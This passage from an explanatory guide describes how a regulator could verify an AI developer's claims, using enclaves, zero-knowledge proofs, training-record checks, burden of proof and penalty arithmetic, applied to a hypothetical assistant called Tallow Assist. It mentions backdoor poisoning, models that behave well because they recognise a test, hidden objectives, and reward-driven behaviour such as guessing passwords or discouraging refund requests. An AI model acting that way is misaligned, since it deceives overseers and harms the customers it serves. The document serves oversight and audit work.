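Tallow could also commit to its training tasks and scoring rules. It would hash each task, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. It could later reveal any single task and prove that the task was in the original set, using only about 30 extra hashes even for a billion items. An official who became suspicious a year later could ask for particular tasks, and Tallow couldn't quietly rewrite them first.

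### Chips that sign what they ran

Someone still has to compare the hashes, and the comparison covers only the copy that person examined. A secure enclave can give human evaluators a protected place to work. It can also compare the hashes itself and sign a record of what it ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind. The enclave starts from a published program, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, using a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The developer and the auditor check the signature before sending the encrypted model and test. After running the test, the enclave signs a second statement, which ties the overall result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. This second statement goes into a public log.

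Customers can use the log too. An enclave that serves the model loads only weights whose hash matches the log, and it signs each answer. This would support Tallow's claim that it deploys the model it tested, at least for customers whose requests go through the enclave.

The prototype was slow. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests through the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. It also had little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each.

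| Setting | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the computing resources needed, and the lack of a GPU accounts for most of the remaining increase. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support enclaves. In 2025, however, these enclaves couldn't span multiple GPUs, which the largest models need.

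The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although its context was also shorter. The enclave can prove that it made the compressed copy from Tallow's original, but not that the two behave alike, so a safety result for the copy would be only approximate evidence about the original.

All of this depends on the chip's maker, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave. Running the same audit on chips from different makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make a leak more likely, since a flaw in any one chip could expose the model.

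### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Neither party has to trust a chip maker, and a false statement has almost no chance of passing.

Roughly, the developer writes the model's calculation as a set of equations that link each intermediate value to the next, then encodes the values as polynomials and commits to them. The checker tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so even one false value would almost certainly make the test fail.

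Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied this to both training and auditing. In their system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to every training example and uses public random numbers to set their order. It then proves that it computed each training step correctly and commits to the final weights. Anyone can then propose an audit, which may be any calculation on the data or weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof.

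They demonstrated it on small image classifiers and a simple film recommender.

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is the recommender ranking a film lower than it should? (estimate within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same, within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Does any of 1,020 training images resemble a rightsholder's picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456, because the developer must prove training twice |

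Cheating would have required either breaking the cryptography or collusion among all of the 75 or more people who had generated a shared random string. But ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone tampered with the data before the developer committed to it.

Proving the training of a large language model is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 18,000 steps would take half a year. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reached 13 billion parameters for a kind of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to a model. Producing a proof took about four minutes, and checking it took under four seconds.

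In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the finished model, the auditor picks the test, and the developer proves the score, all without involving the training run. They estimate that, for 512 tokens of text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They got these figures by adding up the times of separate operations on artificial inputs, not by timing complete proofs.

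Proofs that a model produced a particular answer have advanced fastest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 answers of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64, which even a small regulator could afford. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 of them could expose a secret model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

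Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has proved outputs of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof covers a single token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it writes, and it can't distinguish a reply the provider cut short from a complete one.

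Both systems prove statements about a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between machines. With Sable, the copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A proof about the copy wouldn't establish which model Tallow's customers were using unless Tallow served them the copy.

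In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes leaving the commercial service as it is and proving that a random sample of its calculations was done correctly, with an allowance for rounding. The provider commits to its hidden instructions and number formats as well as its weights. This should be much closer to what an official wants to know, but under the default settings a provider could falsify just under half of the calculations without being caught. The full method has been demonstrated only on small Qwen models.

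*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only the cryptography. It recommends sampling for heavy traffic, and enclaves where all parties trust the hardware maker. An official checking a filing usually needs only occasional audits, so slow proofs may be acceptable.

### Checking a training record

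No one has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of a large language model's entire training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that needs less computation but gives no mathematical guarantee. The inspector must see the data, code and weights, so the check doesn't keep them secret by itself. The developer could allow this inspection on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

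The developer gives the inspector the ordered training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector then makes four checks.

- **Data order.** The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character changes both, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.
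- **Memory.** A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The inspector tests each checkpoint on a sample of the data that supposedly came just before it. Checkpoints that the developer made up don't show this effect.
- **Jumps.** An unusually large change between two checkpoints may mean that the developer joined two training runs together or used extra data.
- **Retraining.** The inspector repeats any suspicious stretch of training and checks that the result is close to the reported checkpoint.

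When run on 1% of the data, the order and memory checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining takes additional computing and requires suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues simulated false accounts of training with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They found the same memory effect in other models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it was stronger in the larger ones.

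Some false accounts would go undetected. A developer could add a modest amount of undisclosed data to a few stretches of training, and the inspector would probably not rerun those stretches. That amount could easily include the 250 or so poisoned documents that can create a backdoor. The developer could also make small direct edits to the weights, or perhaps misreport the settings to disguise a suspicious jump.

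A bigger gap is that the method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. The model generates much of its data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. Anthropic's faulty login tasks were part of this kind of training.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose Tallow proves that its committed model handled 1,000 simple refund requests correctly. The proof would rule out a false score or a substituted model, but it wouldn't show how the model handles complicated requests. The proof would also be valid if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

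Proving how a model was trained wouldn't solve this either. Anthropic could in principle have proved that it trained its model on the login tasks with exactly the scoring rules in its records, but the model would still have learned to guess passwords.

A developer can prove only what it can express as a calculation, such as a score on a list of questions. Nobody knows how to express "the model pursues its declared purpose" that way. Tallow could prove the result of running a lie detector on the model's activations, but the result would be no more reliable than the detector. Liang and colleagues caution against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

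The official can still use these methods with better questions. For example, an enclave could run the model on the 200 pairs of short and long refund requests, so Tallow couldn't say the official had tested the wrong model.

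## Deciding on a filing that is only partly verified

By now the official has tested Tallow Assist, compared Tallow's documents and seen some of its training records. Some of the filing's five claims have held up, others haven't, and at least one will remain unresolved however long the official works on it. The official still has to decide what Tallow may do in the meantime.

### What the regulator can decide

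For each claim, the regulator has up to five options:

- Accept the claim.
- Accept it with conditions, such as a limit on what the model may do or a date for a new test.
- Ask for specified evidence. "Send the scoring rules for all 4,000 training tasks by 15 January" is much harder to evade than "tell us more about your training".
- Treat the claim as unproved. The filing stays in the registry, but the entry notes that nobody has confirmed the claim, and Tallow may not advertise it as checked.
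- Refuse the filing or keep the product off the market, where the law allows.

China's regulator can withhold acceptance and the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but California's attorney general has to go to court.

How to treat an unproved claim depends on why the evidence is missing. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing evidence would have counted against the company. According to Stan, the European Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. But nobody knows how to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, so Tallow's failure to prove it isn't evidence that the model has any. In that case, imposing a condition makes more sense than imposing a penalty.

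### Who should have to prove a claim

American drug law once left safety testing to the manufacturer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts how a company in 1937 sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was toxic. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

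Aircraft makers have to show that a new type of plane is safe. *Certified Safe* credits this system with much of the safety of American commercial aviation, in which only two people died between 2010 and the proposal's publication. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the same default for high-stakes AI. A regulator would assume that a system doesn't meet the requirements until the company deploying it shows that it does, and the company would specify in advance what evidence should count. This seems fair because the developer knows its model best and can usually produce the evidence most cheaply.

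One argument against refusing a filing for lack of proof is that people who would have benefited from a good product have to wait for it. A regulator could also use this power against a company it dislikes, and small developers are less able to afford a long dispute.

A more basic problem is that the proof may not exist. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its own proposal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would require developers to prove their models are safe, but accepts that nobody can yet do this fully for models much more advanced than today's. It concludes that pauses in development will probably be necessary. Someone who expects large benefits from those models could use the same facts to argue against requiring proof.

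Deadlines can limit the harm from delay. The 1938 drug law gave the regulator 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A deadline protects developers from a regulator that never decides, but if the regulator is short of staff, unsafe products may reach the market by default. And 180 days is a long time for an AI model, which may have a successor by then.

The burden of proof should also depend on what the regulator is deciding. Tallow should have to show that its claims are true before it sells a product that could do serious harm. But to fine Tallow for a false statement, the regulator should have to prove that the statement was false and that Tallow lied or was careless. A developer could then lose permission to sell without being accused of dishonesty.

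### How sure the regulator needs to be

A simple calculation shows how the standard should vary with the harm at stake. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, H the harm from accepting a false claim, and D the cost of delaying a product whose claim is true. Accepting the claim is the better bet when:

p × H < (1 − p) × D, so p < D / (D + H)

Suppose a delay would cost Tallow and its customers $1 million, and accepting a false claim would do $10 million of harm. The official can accept the claim if the chance it is false is below about 9%. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the harm could be $10 billion and the cost of delay $100 million, which lowers the limit to about 1%.

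These figures are guesses, especially for disasters that have never happened, so the regulator should leave a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include one in their decisions about risk, to allow for problems such as weak elicitation, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave it out. They point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI regulator should set its limits before it reads a filing, or it may be tempted to adjust them to suit the result.

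The calculation also leaves out the option of asking for more evidence. If a week's work could move p across the limit, the official should usually do that work before deciding.

### Whether a fine deters false statements

In the simplest model, a developer is better off telling the truth if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false statement

Suppose a false statement lets a developer launch earlier and earn an extra $20 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the developer would be $19 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch the false statement. Detection is far from certain. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an American advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. If the chance of detection were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million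 to outweigh the gain.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. A fine of that size would deter the same false statement if the chance of detection were above about 7%.

The simple model omits several other drawbacks of lying, including the chance of being penalized for more than one violation. The penalty section of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI had promised in its new framework to assign each model a risk tier in four categories, but its system cards for GPT-5.6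 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Even if a court imposed the maximum penalty for three violations, the $3 million total would not outweigh a $20 million gain.

Consumer law could cost a developer much more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, as reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and still has to prove its allegations. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum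 penalties for 8,000 customers would cancel out a $20 million gain.

A developer that repeats a false statement to investors may also face shareholder lawsuits and action by securities regulators. Because the company pays the fines, an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date may not care much about them. Chief executives of American public companies must personally certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A legislature could require a similar certification for AI filings.

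The version of the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also includes loss of reputation. A company complies if the cost of complying is less than the chance of detection multiplied by the sum of the fine and the loss of reputation. With a $20 million gain from not complying, a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, the loss of reputation would have to exceed $99 million. A loss that large is plausible for a developer that sells to banks and hospitals, but not for Tallow.

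A regulator that can suspend sales can reduce what a developer gains from a false statement. If the statement brought the launch forward by four weeks, which was worth $20 million, and the regulator stops sales after one week, the developer keeps about $5 million.

None of this deters an honest mistake, because the developer doesn't know it is making one. The threat of a fine for careless errors can still encourage developers to check their claims. But very heavy penalties also have a drawback. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of competing AI companies, finds that a regulator with a low detection rate needs stronger punishments, but that regulators can also punish companies that society would rather leave alone.

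### Fewer and deeper inspections

If penalties are hard to raise, the regulator can try to catch more false statements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a formula for an auditor who inspects m of a company's n controls (its safety rules and procedures) and notices a fault in an inspected control with probability d. The chance of finding a particular fault in c audits is:

1 − (1 − d × m/n)^c

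An auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance of finding it in three. The table applies the formula to a developer that has made 20 claims, one of them false.

| Plan | Chance of noticing that a checked claim is false | Chance of finding the false claim in one inspection | In three inspections |
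|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 20 claims quickly | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Check 4 claims thoroughly | 80% | 16% | 41% |
| Check 8 claims thoroughly | 80% | 32% | 69% |

If a thorough check takes five times as long as a quick one, the top two plans take the same amount of time, and the thorough one is about three times as likely to succeed. Quick checks would be the better choice if they caught 20% of false claims. But the last column overstates how well quick checks work, because it assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of catching a false claim. A superficial question that misses a problem this year will probably miss it again next year.

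New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that 5% is a realistic figure for a quick check. City officials found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. If the comptroller was right about all of them, a thorough review of eight of those companies, chosen at random, would have found about four problems on average.

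Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at AAL-1, their lowest level of assurance, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. A regulator with $3 million could therefore buy five to ten AAL-1 audits or at most three AAL-2 audits. AAL-1 audits can't detect intentional concealment, while AAL-2 audits can detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, though not sophisticated fraud. A regulator worried mainly about cherry-picking should probably buy the AAL-2 audits.

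Deep inspections also work better if the developer doesn't know what the official will check. If Tallow knew in January that the official would inspect its refund tests in March, it could tidy up those tests and neglect everything else. An official can choose the claims at random after the filing arrives, ask for existing records within a day, and pick which live server to examine. Tallow then has to be ready to support all five of its claims, even if the official has time to check only one or two thoroughly.

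A regulator can choose filings to inspect at random and still make some more likely to be chosen than others. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites economic models in which the best policy is to audit at random, with a probability that depends on what the person reported. For example, a regulator could inspect filings with perfect safety scores more often. Every filing should still have some chance of inspection, or developers will learn which kinds are never inspected.

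The same paper describes a "paradox of penalties". Suppose a regulator inspects only as often as it needs to make lying unprofitable. If the legislature doubles the fine, the regulator can halve its inspections, and developers may lie as often as before. In this model, the rate of lying depends on what an inspection costs the regulator and how much the regulator gains by catching a liar. A regulator can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to a fixed number of inspections each year and carrying them out even when inspectors rarely find anything.

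### The decision on Tallow's filing

Suppose the checks on Tallow's five claims produced the following results, all of them invented.

| Claim | Check | Result | Confidence earned | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps customers and follows shop policies | 200 valid refund requests, each in a short and a long version; scoring rules for all 4,000 training tasks | The model put off 4 customers in the short versions and 20 in the long ones; 160 tasks rewarded short conversations | High that the claim is false for long refund requests | Refuse the claim as written; shop staff handle long requests until Tallow retrains the model and repeats the test |
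| Tallow filtered the training data | 4,000 random items; comparison with Tallow's EU summary | 12 items contained personal details; the filing omitted conversations with shoppers | Moderate, since Tallow couldn't prove that it trained on the copy it supplied | Accept once Tallow adds the missing source and the error rate |
| The model gave no harmful answers in 1,000 tests | 1,000 new questions through a customer account | 2 harmful answers | High for similar questions, low for determined attackers | Accept a new sentence giving the official's result, the version and the filters |
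| The model has no hidden objectives | Training records, fine-tuning, activations and an automated auditor | No sign of one | Low | Treat as unproved; a person must approve every refund |
| The tested model is the deployed model | Fingerprints from the tests and from a live server that the official chose | Tallow tested version 2.0, but customers get version 2.1 | High, on the day of the check | Refuse as written; accept once Tallow tests version 2.1 and files its fingerprint |

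The official has good evidence that the sentence about the model's purpose is wrong, but none that Tallow lied. In its design documents, Tallow told engineers to build a model that follows shop policies. The 160 tasks came from a project to reduce waiting times, and nobody had considered what else they might teach the model. An outside assessor who sampled 50 of the 4,000 tasks found none of the 160, but a sample that size would miss them all about 13% of the time. The official should therefore require a correction without seeking a fine. If Tallow files the same sentence next year without fixing the reward, it can no longer claim to have made an honest mistake.

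The claim about hidden objectives remains unverified, but the condition attached to it limits the damage if the claim is false. Suppose the official initially saw a 5% chance that the model had a harmful hidden objective, and the search had a 50% chance of finding one if it existed, which is about how often the better tools succeeded in the *AuditBench* experiments. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2.6%. If the model could pay refunds by itself, a hidden objective might do $100 million of harm. With a delay still costing $1 million, the official should allow the sale only if the probability is below about 1%, so the answer should be no. If requiring a person to approve refunds reduces the possible harm to $10 million, that limit rises to 9%, and the official can let Tallow sell the product.

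Approval wouldn't help customers whom the model talks out of asking for a refund, because they never send a request to be approved. The shops should therefore also keep customers' conversations with the model, where the law allows, and let the official grade a random sample every three months.

Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. In Tallow's case it need not, because the faults are limited and the shops' staff can work around them. The registry should show the decision on each claim separately. If it showed only "accepted", Tallow could truthfully tell customers that the regulator had accepted a filing that denied any hidden objectives.

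### When to reopen the decision

The official should agree with Tallow in advance on what will reopen the decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't carry out hidden plans, recommends that developers state which changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate their argument. For Tallow, the list might look like this.

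| Event | What to reopen | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Tallow changes the weights, filters or standing instructions | The test results and the claim that the tested and deployed models match | File new fingerprints and repeat the agreed tests |
| Tallow changes what training rewards | The claim about the model's purpose | Repeat the 200 pairs of refund requests |
| The model gets a new tool or a new kind of customer | The condition on hidden objectives | Estimate the possible harm again |
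| An incident occurs | Every claim that the incident puts in doubt | Get logs from both Tallow and the victim |
| Another filing contradicts this one | The claim on which they differ | Ask Tallow which is right and have it correct the other |
| Researchers publish a better test | Any claim still marked as unproved | Run the test |

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a thorough review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. For things that can change daily, such as a live service's settings, they recommend continuous automatic monitoring.

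The regulator will learn of some of these events only if someone reports them. The European Commission has opened separate channels for the public, for companies that build on a general-purpose model and for whistleblowers, according to 高. The shops that use Tallow Assist would need a similar channel, since they may notice a change before Tallow does.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows why a regulator should also settle in advance what evidence it will get after an incident. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In its November complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Tallow's regulator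 could accept the filing on the condition that it receives specific logs within three days of any incident.

An incident should normally reopen only the claims it affects. If every report put the whole product at risk, Tallow would have a strong reason to hide incidents. The regulator should treat a hidden incident much more severely than a reported one, and should tell Tallow so when it accepts the filing.
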